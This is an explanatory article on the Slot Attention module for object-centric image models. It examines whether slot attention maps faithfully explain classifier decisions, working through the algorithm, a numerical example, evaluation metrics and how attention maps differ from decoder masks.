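# Slot Attention and its attention maps as explanations of image model decisions

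## The argument that slot attention maps explain decisions

Slot Attention is a component for neural networks that process images. It divides a description of the whole picture among a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) called slots. The aim is for each slot to describe one object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the module. Much of the later work on object-centric learning, which tries to make networks represent a scene as a collection of separate things, builds on it.

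Each slot comes with an attention map, an image of the regions the slot drew on. For a photograph of a bird beside a pond, one map might highlight the bird and another the water. The network does a good deal of computation between the pixels and the final answer, and the map records only one step of it. Still, it is natural to read the map as an explanation, on the reasoning that the network singled out the bird, so the bird must be what it classified. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes attention-based displays in general as widely adopted in the field because they point directly at regions of the image.

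### Patches and receptive fields

Slot Attention works on feature vectors rather than directly on pixels. A neural network called an encoder first turns the image into a grid of these vectors, one for each patch. Each vector typically holds a few hundred numbers, and the encoder is trained so that they capture useful properties such as edges, textures or the presence of feathers.

One common type of encoder, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, then slides more filters across the result, and so on through many layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other common type, the vision transformer. The transformer cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with P = 16 yields 196 patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies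 the list by a trained matrix, and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. Further layers then mix information between patches.

Because of that mixing, a patch's final feature vector can also reflect what lies outside the patch. A feature vector's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, the receptive field is limited but grows with depth. With filters three pixels wide that move one pixel at a time, n layers give a receptive field 2n + 1 pixels wide, and layers that shrink the grid multiply the width further.

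Some pixels in the receptive field influence the output more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence as the derivative of an output with respect to that pixel, or how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They proved that in many cases influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. The region with substantial influence widens only with the square root of the number of layers, so it takes up a smaller share of the full receptive field in deeper networks, although the region also grows during training. For a patch in the middle of a bird, the bird therefore usually has more influence than the distant background.

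This reassurance doesn't extend to vision transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the self-attention layers in these models are global, so every patch can take in information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. The receptive field of each feature vector is therefore the entire image. How much information a patch actually takes in from the others depends on training and has to be measured.

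### What attention computes

Attention is a way of gathering information selectively. It starts with a query, a vector that represents what to look for. Every input supplies a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which is the content the input has to contribute. The comparison is a dot product, a single number that is large when two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. For many queries at once, with Q, K and V standing for the stacked queries, keys and values and D for the length of a key, the formula is:

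Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V

If three patches receive scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by √D, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights can be very small but are never exactly zero, so even the patch with the lowest score contributes to the average, in this case nine percent of it.

In a transformer's self-attention, the patches provide the queries, keys and values. Slot Attention takes the queries from the slots instead, and normalises the weights differently so that the slots compete for patches. A slot's attention map is its weights laid out over the grid of patches.

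### Why one vector per object

A standard image classifier compresses the whole scene into a single vector before it assigns a category. This works very well for naming the main subject of a photograph, but less well for recording a scene with several objects, because the vector's layout doesn't separate the numbers that describe a red cube from those that describe the blue ball next to it.

Locatello and colleagues wanted a set of vectors in a common format, each of which could represent any object. They compared slots to "object files", a term from psychology for the temporary records people use to keep track of individual things. A network with such a format should handle new combinations of familiar objects, and more objects than appeared in its training data. The hoped-for benefits include learning from fewer examples and better performance in visual reasoning and in simulating physical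 interactions. In *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, Akan (2025) argues more broadly that the physical world consists of parts that recombine, that people reason about it in those terms, and that networks that learn only statistical correlations tend to fail when known objects appear in new arrangements. Akan also presents object-centric representations as a foundation for more interpretable visual understanding.

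Training usually needs no labels. In the standard pipeline, as *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025) describes it, an encoder produces the feature grid, Slot Attention gathers the grid into slots, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the slots alone. The reconstruction error is the training signal, and nothing in the procedure involves decisions or explanations.

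*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reported a consistent lack of empirical support for claims that object-centric methods learn from fewer examples or help identify causal mechanisms. Most papers instead measure how well the predicted regions match the outlines of real objects. A high score on that measure does not show how a classifier built on the model's slots reaches a decision.

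### Faithful and plausible explanations

Here, an explanation of a decision is an account of why a network produced a particular output for a particular input. A heat map gives a modest explanation, that the highlighted regions mattered more to the output than the rest. Erasing those regions tests this explanation, because the prediction should change if it is correct.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that are often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct.

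Jacovi and Goldberg show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful by imagining a system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A person who finds a map sensible has compared it with how a person would do the task, not with what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might rely on a risk score and its accompanying explanation.

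They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this definition for explanations of language models.

Explanations can also be divided into those produced after the fact and those built into the model. An after-the-fact method probes a trained network, for example by searching for the smallest part of an image that preserves the prediction. A built-in explanation is a by-product of making the prediction. Slot attention maps are built in, since they show the weights the network uses to fill the slots. This is an advantage because nobody has to guess the weights.

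This argument does not settle whether the maps are faithful to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone proves it. They cite attention as an example, since by 2020 researchers were already disputing whether attention weights in language models explain predictions. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that attention maps in image models identify the regions that received more attention but do not by themselves give a causal explanation.

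### What the designers of Slot Attention claimed

In the original Slot Attention paper, Locatello and colleagues trained one version of their model to reconstruct images and another to predict the properties of each object in a scene, such as its shape, colour and position. The second version's attention maps separated the objects even though it had not been trained on object outlines. The team concluded that the maps could be useful for debugging the model and interpreting its predictions.

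The Slot Attention paper's broader impact statement, a section on possible consequences of the research, notes that the experiments used only artificially generated images and that what the slots specialise in depends on the task. Someone who worries that the slots have specialised in unwanted ways can look at the attention maps to see how the input features are distributed across the slots. The statement calls for more work on explaining the network's overall predictions, especially where people cannot interpret the input features. It says only that the maps may serve as "a step towards more transparent and interpretable predictions".

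Slots average feature vectors, not pixels. If a slot took most of its content from a certain patch, its attention map shows where that patch's feature vector sits on the grid, but not what information the encoder put into the vector.

### The argument in three premises

The statement leaves a gap between checking how slots divide an image and explaining what the network decided. Anyone who presents a slot attention map as an explanation has to cross that gap, and the reasoning needed to do so runs roughly as follows:

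1. Each slot stands for one object.
2. A slot's map shows where the slot's content came from.
3. The decision depends on the slots in a way that people can read.

Therefore, the maps show which objects the decision rests on.

The conclusion is reasonable if all three premises hold. But they concern different parts of the network, and any one can fail while the others hold. For example, a slot might cover half a bird and the branch beneath it. Its map could then accurately show where the slot's content came from without picking out an object.

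The claim about where content came from can't be taken for granted, because a map assigns weights to patches, and the receptive field of a patch's feature vector may carry in information from far outside the patch. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found that in modern vision transformers the features of one part of an object encode information about the whole object.

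The last premise concerns how the classifier uses the slots. If it scores each slot separately and adds up the scores, a reader can see how much each slot contributed, but the contributions are much harder to separate if further layers combine the slots. Some designs, such as SCOUTER, try to avoid this problem by giving each category its own slot.

The premises, like faithfulness, can hold to a degree. But even when they mostly hold, a small amount of stray information can have a large effect. For example, whether a scene shows water or land is a single yes-or-no fact, which takes up very little room in a vector of several hundred numbers.

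### A waterbird on land

The well-known Waterbirds dataset illustrates the difficulty. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or as a landbird. In the training images, 95 percent of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95 percent of landbirds against a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, averaged 97.3 percent accuracy but reached 60.0 percent on its worst combination of bird and background. Researchers still use the dataset to test whether models rely on backgrounds, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

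Suppose a classifier built on Slot Attention receives a picture of a gull in a bamboo forest. One slot's map covers only the gull, and the other slots divide up the forest. The classifier outputs "landbird". What can we conclude about the error from the gull's map?

The map is compatible with several explanations of the error. The most obvious is that the classifier relied on the gull and misclassified it, perhaps because of its shape or plumage, in which case the remedy would be more pictures of gulls. But the forest may have caused the error in any of three ways. The feature vectors over the gull may have already contained information about the forest before Slot Attention ran. The gull's slot may have included a little of the forest through weights too small to show in the display. Or the classifier may have used another slot instead of the gull's. In these three cases, more pictures of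 gulls in their usual surroundings would do little to fix the error.

Changing the image would help tell these accounts apart. If someone pastes the same gull onto a lake and the output switches to "waterbird", the background made the difference, even if the gull's map looks the same in both pictures. The map alone cannot show this because it describes one image, not what the model would output for another.

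There is evidence that this kind of hidden influence occurs in practice. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compared bird classifiers on a harder version of the task, with 200 species and misleading backgrounds. The models did not use Slot Attention, but one resembled it in encoding the full image before applying a mask that selected the bird. The mask came from a segmentation model trained for the purpose. This classifier scored 90.7 percent on ordinary photographs and 74.8 percent on the misleading ones. When the mask removed the background before encoding, the scores were 91.4 and 88.8 percent. Selecting the bird after encoding had left enough of the background in the features to lower the score on the misleading images by 14 percentage points.

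## How Slot Attention divides an image among slots

Slot Attention would produce the gull's map in that example by repeating a short calculation several times on the encoder's output to determine what share of each patch goes to each slot. Most of the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### Starting slots

The encoder produces N feature vectors, x₁ to x_N, one for each patch. The user chooses the number of slots, K, in advance. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes with at most six objects.

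The network draws each slot's starting vector at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with one mean and one spread for each of the vector's 64 numbers. Training adjusts these means and spreads, but all the slots share them, so no slot is specialised at the start.

Each slot needs a different starting vector because the rest of the algorithm treats all slots alike. Two slots with the same starting vector would receive the same update in every round and stay identical.

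### One round of attention

Each round compares every slot with every patch. Before the comparison, a step called layer normalisation rescales each vector so that its numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then applies a learned scale and shift. One trained matrix, k, turns each patch into a key, and another, v, turns it into a value. A third, q, turns each slot into a query. Keys and queries have the same length, D, so the network can take their dot product. The score of patch i with slot j is

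Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

A softmax then turns the scores of each patch into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all K slots, so each patch's shares add up to one. Slot j's attention map is its shares laid out over the grid of patches.

The shares also determine what goes into the slot. Since a slot that covers a large area has a larger total share than one that covers a small area, the network first divides each slot's shares by their total. The results are the update weights, Wᵢⱼ, which add up to one over the patches. The slot's update is the average of the patches' values under these weights:

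uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ), where Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₙ Aₙⱼ

The code adds 10⁻⁸ to the shares to avoid dividing by zero. When Locatello and colleagues used a weighted sum without the division, training was less stable and the results were clearly worse.

A gated recurrent unit, a small learned network originally designed for processing sequences, blends the old slot with the update. For each of the slot's numbers, it computes a gate value between 0 and 1, which sets how far that number moves from its old value towards a new one. A second small network, the residual network, then computes a correction and adds it to the slot. Both networks use the same weights for every slot.

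The model then repeats the comparison with the new slots, using the same matrices and patches. The original model runs three rounds in training. In the team's visualizations, the maps from the first round still mix parts of several objects, but by the second round most slots cover a single object. Training with one round gave worse results, and training with more than three slowed learning. Once the model was trained, though, running extra rounds usually improved the maps, especially in crowded scenes.

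### Why the slots compete

Slot Attention differs from ordinary attention in how it applies the softmax. In ordinary attention, each query's weights over the inputs sum to one, and they are computed independently of the other queries' weights. Ten queries could therefore all focus on the same bird, with none focusing on the pond.

In Slot Attention, each patch's attention weights sum to one across the slots. If one slot's share of a patch rises, the other slots' combined share falls by the same amount. The literature calls this competition. Locatello and colleagues tested its importance by normalising over the patches instead, as ordinary attention does. The slots then had no way to exchange information, and performance dropped significantly.

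The rule also means that every part of the image is assigned to slots. The attention weights for a patch of empty sky must sum to one across the slots, just as they do for a patch on the gull. So the fact that a slot covers the sky is not evidence that the sky mattered.

### A worked example

This small example of the grouping leaves out the learned parts and the scaling by √D. Three patches have feature vectors (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), so the first two are similar and the third is different. Slot 1 starts at (1, 0) and slot 2 at (0, 1).

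| Patch | Score with slot 1 | Score with slot 2 | Slot 1's share | Slot 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Slot 1's shares add up to 1.73. Dividing each share by that total gives update weights of about 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, and the weighted average of the patches is (1.65, 0.35). The same steps move slot 2 to (0.51, 1.49). Each slot is now closer to the patches it already had most of.

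In the second round, slot 1's shares therefore become 0.91, 0.76 and 0.09. The process reinforces itself over further rounds until the shares settle at about 0.94, 0.79 and 0.06. The third patch still makes up about 3.5 percent of slot 1's average.

Adding a third slot shows how the slots compete. If the third slot is an exact copy of slot 1, the two get equal shares of each patch, and slot 1's first-round share of patch (2, 0) falls from 0.88 to 0.47. Under ordinary attention, slot 1's weights on the three patches would be 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 regardless of the number of other slots.

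### The order of patches and slots

Locatello and colleagues proved two properties of the algorithm, which they combined in one equation. If π₁ is any reordering of the patches and π₂ any reordering of the slots, then

SlotAttention(π₁ · patches, π₂ · slots) = π₂ · SlotAttention(patches, slots)

The first property, permutation invariance, means that shuffling the patches doesn't change the result. The patches enter the result only through a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Slot Attention therefore has no built-in information about where a patch lies in the image. To add this information, the original model takes each patch's distances from the four borders of the image and adds a learned transformation of these four numbers to the patch's feature vector. The model separated objects much less well without this addition.

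The second property, permutation equivariance, means that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Any slot can therefore hold any object, and users can add slots after training for more crowded scenes. But a slot's number doesn't indicate what it holds, so the third slot may hold the gull in one photograph and a patch of water in the next, or different things in two runs on the same photograph.

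Jia, Liu and Huang (2022), in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization*, argued that randomly started slots may compete for the same object if they happen to start close together, so they gave each slot its own learned starting vector. On photographs of dogs, this change alone lowered the overlap between predicted and true dog regions from 71.0 to 64.5 percent. When they also changed how the training signal passes through the rounds, the overlap rose to 82.5 percent, but the same training change raised it to 80.9 percent with random starts. With learned starts, individual slots did take on lasting roles, such as a certain colour or area of the image.

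### Training by reconstruction

The matrices, the gated unit and the encoder all need training. In the 2020 object discovery experiments, the training signal was how well the model reconstructed the image from its slots.

The decoder works on one slot at a time. It copies the slot's vector onto every cell of a small grid, adds information about each cell's position, and runs the grid through several convolutional layers until it reaches the size of the image. The output has four numbers per pixel: three for colour and one for how strongly the slot claims that pixel. A softmax across the slots turns the claims into decoder masks, which add up to one at every pixel. If x̂ⱼ is the picture drawn from slot j and mⱼ its mask, the full reconstruction is

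x̂ = Σⱼ mⱼ ⊙ x̂ⱼ

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The loss is the mean squared difference between x̂ and the original image. Every step of the model is differentiable, so gradient descent can trace the error back through the decoder and the rounds of attention to the encoder, and adjust all of them together.

This loss has no term for objects. The usual explanation for why objects still emerge is that the slots are a bottleneck. Each slot has only 64 numbers, and the decoder renders each slot separately. If two slots each held half of a red cube and half of a blue ball, both would have to encode two shapes, two colours and two positions. Giving each slot one whole object takes less information.

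This tends to happen but is not guaranteed. Locatello and colleagues note that the module could equally group by colour or area, and in rare cases their model divided images into stripes.

### How researchers score the regions

To check whether the slots have found the objects, researchers turn the masks into regions by assigning each pixel to the slot whose mask has the largest value there. They then compare these regions with outlines drawn by people or, for rendered scenes, supplied by the graphics software. Most papers score this match in one or both of two ways.

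The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, looks at pairs of pixels. A pair counts as an agreement if the two pixels are in the same region in both the prediction and the truth, or in different regions in both. The Rand index, R, is the fraction of pairs that agree. Since random regions also agree on many pairs, the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, E:

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is the score expected by chance. FG-ARI, the foreground version, is calculated the same way but only on pixels that belong to a true object. Papers often multiply both scores by 100.

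Mean best overlap (mBO) scores each true object by its highest intersection over union with any predicted region, then averages these scores over all objects. Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Instance mBO counts every object separately, while class mBO merges all objects of the same category, so a slot that holds three sheep scores well on class mBO but badly on instance mBO.

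The same prediction can score high on one metric and low on another, as examples in *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) show. In one, the model captures the foreground object well but breaks the background into many pieces, so FG-ARI is almost perfect at 0.958 while ARI is only 0.310. In another, the model captures the background well but fragments the object. ARI is then 0.939, while FG-ARI is 0.455 and mBO is 0.381.

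FG-ARI can be misleading for photographs that show a single object. All the foreground pixels belong together, so a region that covers the entire image groups them correctly. *SPOT* (2023) tested this on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, many with only one large object. Putting all the pixels of each image into one region gave an FG-ARI of 49.9, the highest of any method in the comparison. mBO would penalise such a region for everything it covers beyond the object. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) found that the ranking of models changes substantially depending on which score is used.

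### The 2020 results

Locatello and colleagues reported FG-ARI on three sets of computer-generated images. CLEVR6 has rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, such as cubes and spheres. Multi-dSprites has up to five flat coloured shapes per image, and Tetrominoes has three Tetris-like blocks. They compared Slot Attention with two earlier object-discovery models, IODINE and MONet, and with a plain network that mapped the encoder's features directly to a list of slots.

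| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Plain network | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The scores are averages over five training runs, except that the Tetrominoes figure for Slot Attention leaves out one run in which the model produced stripes. Slot Attention mostly matched the best earlier model, and its bigger advantage was training speed. Training on CLEVR6 with eight graphics processors took about 24 hours, compared with about seven days for IODINE. Slot Attention also scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, so it didn't depend on colour alone.

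These results date from early in the field, and FG-ARI is a lenient measure. Slot Attention typically spread the plain background evenly across all its slots, which did not lower its score.

Reconstructing pixels did not work on photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) argued that reconstructing pixels rewards getting simple properties such as colour right, which identifies objects only when each has a distinct colour. Its model, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention but instead reconstructs feature vectors from DINO, a vision transformer trained on a large image collection without labels. These features vary little within an object, so a slot that covers one whole object can reproduce them well.

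The change raised instance mBO on Pascal VOC from 24.6 for the original Slot Attention to 44.0 for DINOSAUR, as listed in *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026). *MUFASA*'s best model, which applies Slot Attention to several layers of the DINO encoder, reaches 51.3. The original version is now mainly a baseline, and *Slot-RAE* (2026) beat it on every measure on both Pascal VOC and the more crowded COCO photographs.

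Models that reconstruct images better don't always group them better. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, models with lower reconstruction error tended to have higher ARI. But on a set of scenes with textured objects, Jia and colleagues raised FG-ARI from the original model's 62.4 to 80.5 while reconstruction error rose slightly.

### Slot Attention as soft clustering

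Readers who know some statistics may recognise the algorithm as a relative of k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into K clusters. k-means alternates between two steps. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. Soft k-means replaces the all-or-nothing assignment with shares:

share of centre j in point i = exp(−β‖sⱼ − xᵢ‖²) / Σₗ exp(−β‖sₗ − xᵢ‖²)

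Here ‖sⱼ − xᵢ‖ is the distance between centre and point, and β sets how sharp the assignment is. Each centre then moves to the average of the points, weighted by its share of each point. Apart from the learned parts, this is a round of Slot Attention with distances in place of dot products.

The two measures are closely related, because the squared distance expands to ‖sⱼ‖² − 2 sⱼ · xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The last term doesn't depend on sⱼ, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a dot product and a penalty on the length of sⱼ. If all the slots have the same length, the penalty cancels too, and the two methods assign points identically once β is adjusted by a factor of two. Otherwise, the dot product lets longer slots take larger shares.

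Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, drew a more exact parallel between Slot Attention and a statistical model that groups points by their direction. Fitting that model also involves computing shares and then updating each cluster's direction, but it tracks the fraction of all points that each cluster holds as well. Slot Attention loses this fraction when it divides by the total share, so a slot with one percent of the image and a slot with half of it receive averages of roughly the same size. Krimmel and colleagues proved that no formula can recover the fraction from the update in all cases.

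Losing the fraction affects results when the number of slots changes. Krimmel and colleagues replaced the average with a sum divided by the number of patches, which preserves the fraction. They trained models with 11 slots on rendered scenes of up to 10 scanned objects, then tested them with 24 slots on scenes of up to 23. The original version had an FG-ARI of 0.647 and the modified one 0.722. A weighted sum had performed poorly in 2020, but that test apparently did not scale the sum down.

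### Removing the learned parts

Slot Attention is close to clustering, but its learned parts appear to contribute a good deal to the grouping. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues removed the gated unit, the layer normalisation and the three matrices, which left a version of soft k-means with dot products. On CLEVR6, this version had an FG-ARI of 75.5, compared with 98.8 for the full module.

Joy, Rasal and colleagues repeated the exercise on photographs in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) and got a different result. Their simplified slot attention also drops the residual network, so its grouping step has no trainable parameters. Each round computes dot products, applies the softmax over slots and takes the weighted average, as in the worked example above.

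The team used Pascal VOC images and the setup of DINOSAUR. A frozen DINO encoder turned each image into 196 patches of 768 numbers each, and the grouping step sorted them into six slots. A decoder then learned to reconstruct the DINO features from the slots. The team tried six grouping methods and kept everything else the same. The table shows instance mBO, calculated separately from the shares in the grouping step and from the decoder masks, and FG-ARI, calculated from the shares.

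| Grouping method | mBO from shares | mBO from decoder masks | FG-ARI from shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot Attention | 38.3 | 35.3 | 0.186 |
| Simplified slot attention | 37.4 | 32.2 | 0.155 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 29.9 | 0.222 |
| k-means | 30.5 | 27.5 | 0.259 |
| Soft k-means on a sphere | 19.1 | 15.6 | 0.204 |
| Simplified, with a sum instead of an average | 19.2 | 22.2 | 0.499 |

Without any learned parts, the grouping step scored within one point of the full module on instance mBO, and the two were nearly equal on class mBO, at 40.9 and 40.8. The full module's score is close to the 39.5 that *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reported with the same type of decoder, so the full module was not a badly trained baseline.

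The other rows show which parts of the simple rule matter. Soft k-means uses the same weighted average but measures distance, and it tends to produce regions that are too coarse. The spherical version rescales every centre to length one after each round, which worsens the results much more.

The last row shows a version that keeps the competition but drops the division by the total share. Over the rounds, one slot after another shrinks to zero, until only a few remain. Joy and colleagues explain the collapse with an energy function, a quantity that this version lowers at every step. In the limit of very sharp assignments, the energy is −½ Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖², where cⱼ is the sum of all the patches in slot j. Splitting a slot's patches into two groups with sums a and b changes ‖a + b‖² into ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which lowers the energy only if the dot product a · b is negative. Groups whose sums point in broadly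 similar directions therefore merge. The collapsed version still has the highest FG-ARI in the table, 0.499, and *SPOT* obtained the same score, reported on a different scale, by putting every pixel in one region.

The learned parts seem to improve what the slots contain. With the full module, the decoder reconstructed the features slightly more accurately (error 0.382 versus 0.390), and its masks fitted the objects about three points better. Joy and colleagues suggest that the gated unit dampens each update and that the key and query matrices amount to a learned measure of similarity, but they did not test either idea.

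They conclude that the learned parts build on a clustering mechanism that competition already provides. That is a reasonable conclusion from the experiment, but the features also account for much of the result. In 2020 the encoder learned its features from scratch by reconstructing pixels, and removing the learned parts lowered FG-ARI by 23 points. In 2026 the features came from DINO, where patches of the same object already resemble each other. The two studies used different images and different scores, so the features may not be the whole reason for the gap. But *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* gives further evidence that features matter, since ordinary k-means on DINO features separated objects in complex rendered scenes better than Slot Attention trained on pixels.

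Good features are not sufficient either. In the same paper, when the full module received frozen DINO features but was trained to reconstruct pixels, the masks turned into stripes. Evidently, the learned parts can shift the grouping away from objects if doing so helps with the training task. So a slot's map reflects which patches have similar features, but the training task may have changed how similarity is measured.

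Joy and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They used one dataset, one frozen encoder and three training runs per method. Their energy function describes the version that collapses, and they have no similar analysis of the simplified version that works. Reconstructing DINO features is also an undemanding task, and the simplified slots might do worse on tasks where their exact content matters more, such as generating images. The study did not include a classifier.

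## What the attention map measures

A typical figure in a Slot Attention paper shows an image followed by a row of smaller pictures, one per slot, with each slot's region highlighted. Captions often call these pictures masks, but the word covers several quantities. *SPOT* uses "slot-attention masks" for maps from both the Slot Attention module and the decoder, and Bock and colleagues also note that either can supply the regions. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the attention symbol in its formulas for the update weights.

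### Three pictures of a slot

| Picture | Inputs | Adds up to one | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Patches and the slots from the previous round | Across slots, at each patch | Gives the update weights after rescaling |
| Update weights | Attention map | Across patches, for each slot | Set each patch's weight in the slot's average |
| Decoder mask | Finished slots | Across slots, at each pixel or patch | Combines the slots' reconstructions |

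A classifier built on Slot Attention takes the slots as input. The update weights affect the slots most directly, because they set how much of each patch goes into a slot. The attention map affects the slots only through the update weights, and the classifier does not use the decoder mask. Locatello and colleagues point out that a trained model can produce slots without its decoder, and their property-prediction model never had one.

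A slot's update weights are its attention map rescaled, so pictures of the two look identical if the display scales brightness to make the highest value white. The difference appears when slots are compared. Suppose the gull photograph has 196 patches, 20 on the gull and 176 on the forest, and the model has two slots. The gull's slot gets 0.95 of the attention from each gull patch and 0.05 from each forest patch, and the forest's slot gets the rest.

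Both attention maps then have a bright region with a value of 0.95. But the shares add up to 27.8 for the gull's slot and 168.2 for the forest's slot, so a gull patch has an update weight of 0.034 in its slot and a forest patch only 0.0056 in its own. The forest patches' faint shares in the gull's slot together make up 32 percent of that slot's average, which is one form of leakage.

The decoder mask comes from a later stage than the attention map. In the original model, it is some evidence of what the slots contain, since the decoder has no other information about the image. But a decoder can fill in a shape it learned in training, so a complete outline in the mask does not prove that the slot recorded the whole outline.

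*SPOT* uses a different decoder, a transformer that predicts the image's features patch by patch. At each patch, it computes attention weights over the slots, and the average of these weights in its last layer serves as the mask. The decoder also receives the true features of the earlier patches, even at test time. Its masks therefore depend on the image as well as the slots, so they are less direct evidence of what the slots contain.

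### Where attention maps and decoder masks disagree

A slot's attention map and its decoder mask can cover different areas. Zhang and colleagues developed MESH, a version of Slot Attention that adjusts the scores in a few extra steps so that most of the resulting weights are close to zero. On images of flat coloured shapes, its attention maps covered only a small region inside each shape, while its decoder masks covered the whole shape. They attribute this to the convolutional encoder having already moved information from a shape's edges to its centre, where the slot could collect it. They found that the original Slot Attention usually attends to the whole object.

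*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) reports the same pattern in a model that combines slots with logical rules. One of the model's tasks was to add up the digits in an image, with the sum as the only training label. The attention weights often fell on small regions within objects, while the decoder masks covered nearly all of each object. The model also used MESH, so the finding may not carry over to the original Slot Attention module.

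If the feature vectors in the small bright region of a playing card's attention map already contained information about the rest of the card, then the model in that study had not ignored the rest, even though someone who saw only the map might conclude that it had.

Even when the attention map and the decoder mask cover roughly the same area, neither is consistently more accurate. *SPOT* scored both on COCO photographs under several training methods. In self-training, a second copy of the model learns to match its attention maps to the first copy's decoder masks. In the last row, the decoder also has to predict the patches in varying orders.

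| Training | mBO, attention map | mBO, decoder mask | FG-ARI, attention map | FG-ARI, decoder mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 30.0 | 32.0 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| With self-training | 33.2 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 22.5 |
| With self-training and varied order | 33.7 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 36.6 |

The decoder masks fit better than the attention maps at first, but after self-training the attention maps fit better. *SPOT* attributes this to the decoder's tendency to rely on earlier patches and neglect the slots, which is harder to do when the patch order varies. In the last row, which of the two is better depends on the score used. On Pascal VOC, where Joy and colleagues used a simpler decoder, the full module's attention maps scored three points higher in mBO.

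*Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* found that decoder masks generally matched the objects better than attention maps did, but not in every image. The paper therefore did not use decoder masks as a training target for the attention maps, since a bad mask would make a good map worse.

*From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (Seong, Moon and Heo, 2026) gives a reason why attention maps and decoder masks disagree in video models. Attention compares feature vectors patch by patch, so its maps have sharp edges but can include distant patches that merely look similar. The decoder is trained to minimise squared error, so when several predictions are plausible, it tends to output their average. This makes its masks smooth and coherent but blurred at the edges.

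Seong and colleagues then used the attention maps and the decoder masks to correct each other. When they trained the decoder with groupings from the attention maps, mBO on rendered videos rose from 31.4 to 33.2, while FG-ARI fell from 70.8 to 70.0. When they trained the encoder with groupings from the decoder masks, FG-ARI rose to 72.2 and mBO stayed about the same. The maps and the masks evidently each contained information about the objects that the other lacked.

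### Attention maps in the property-prediction experiment

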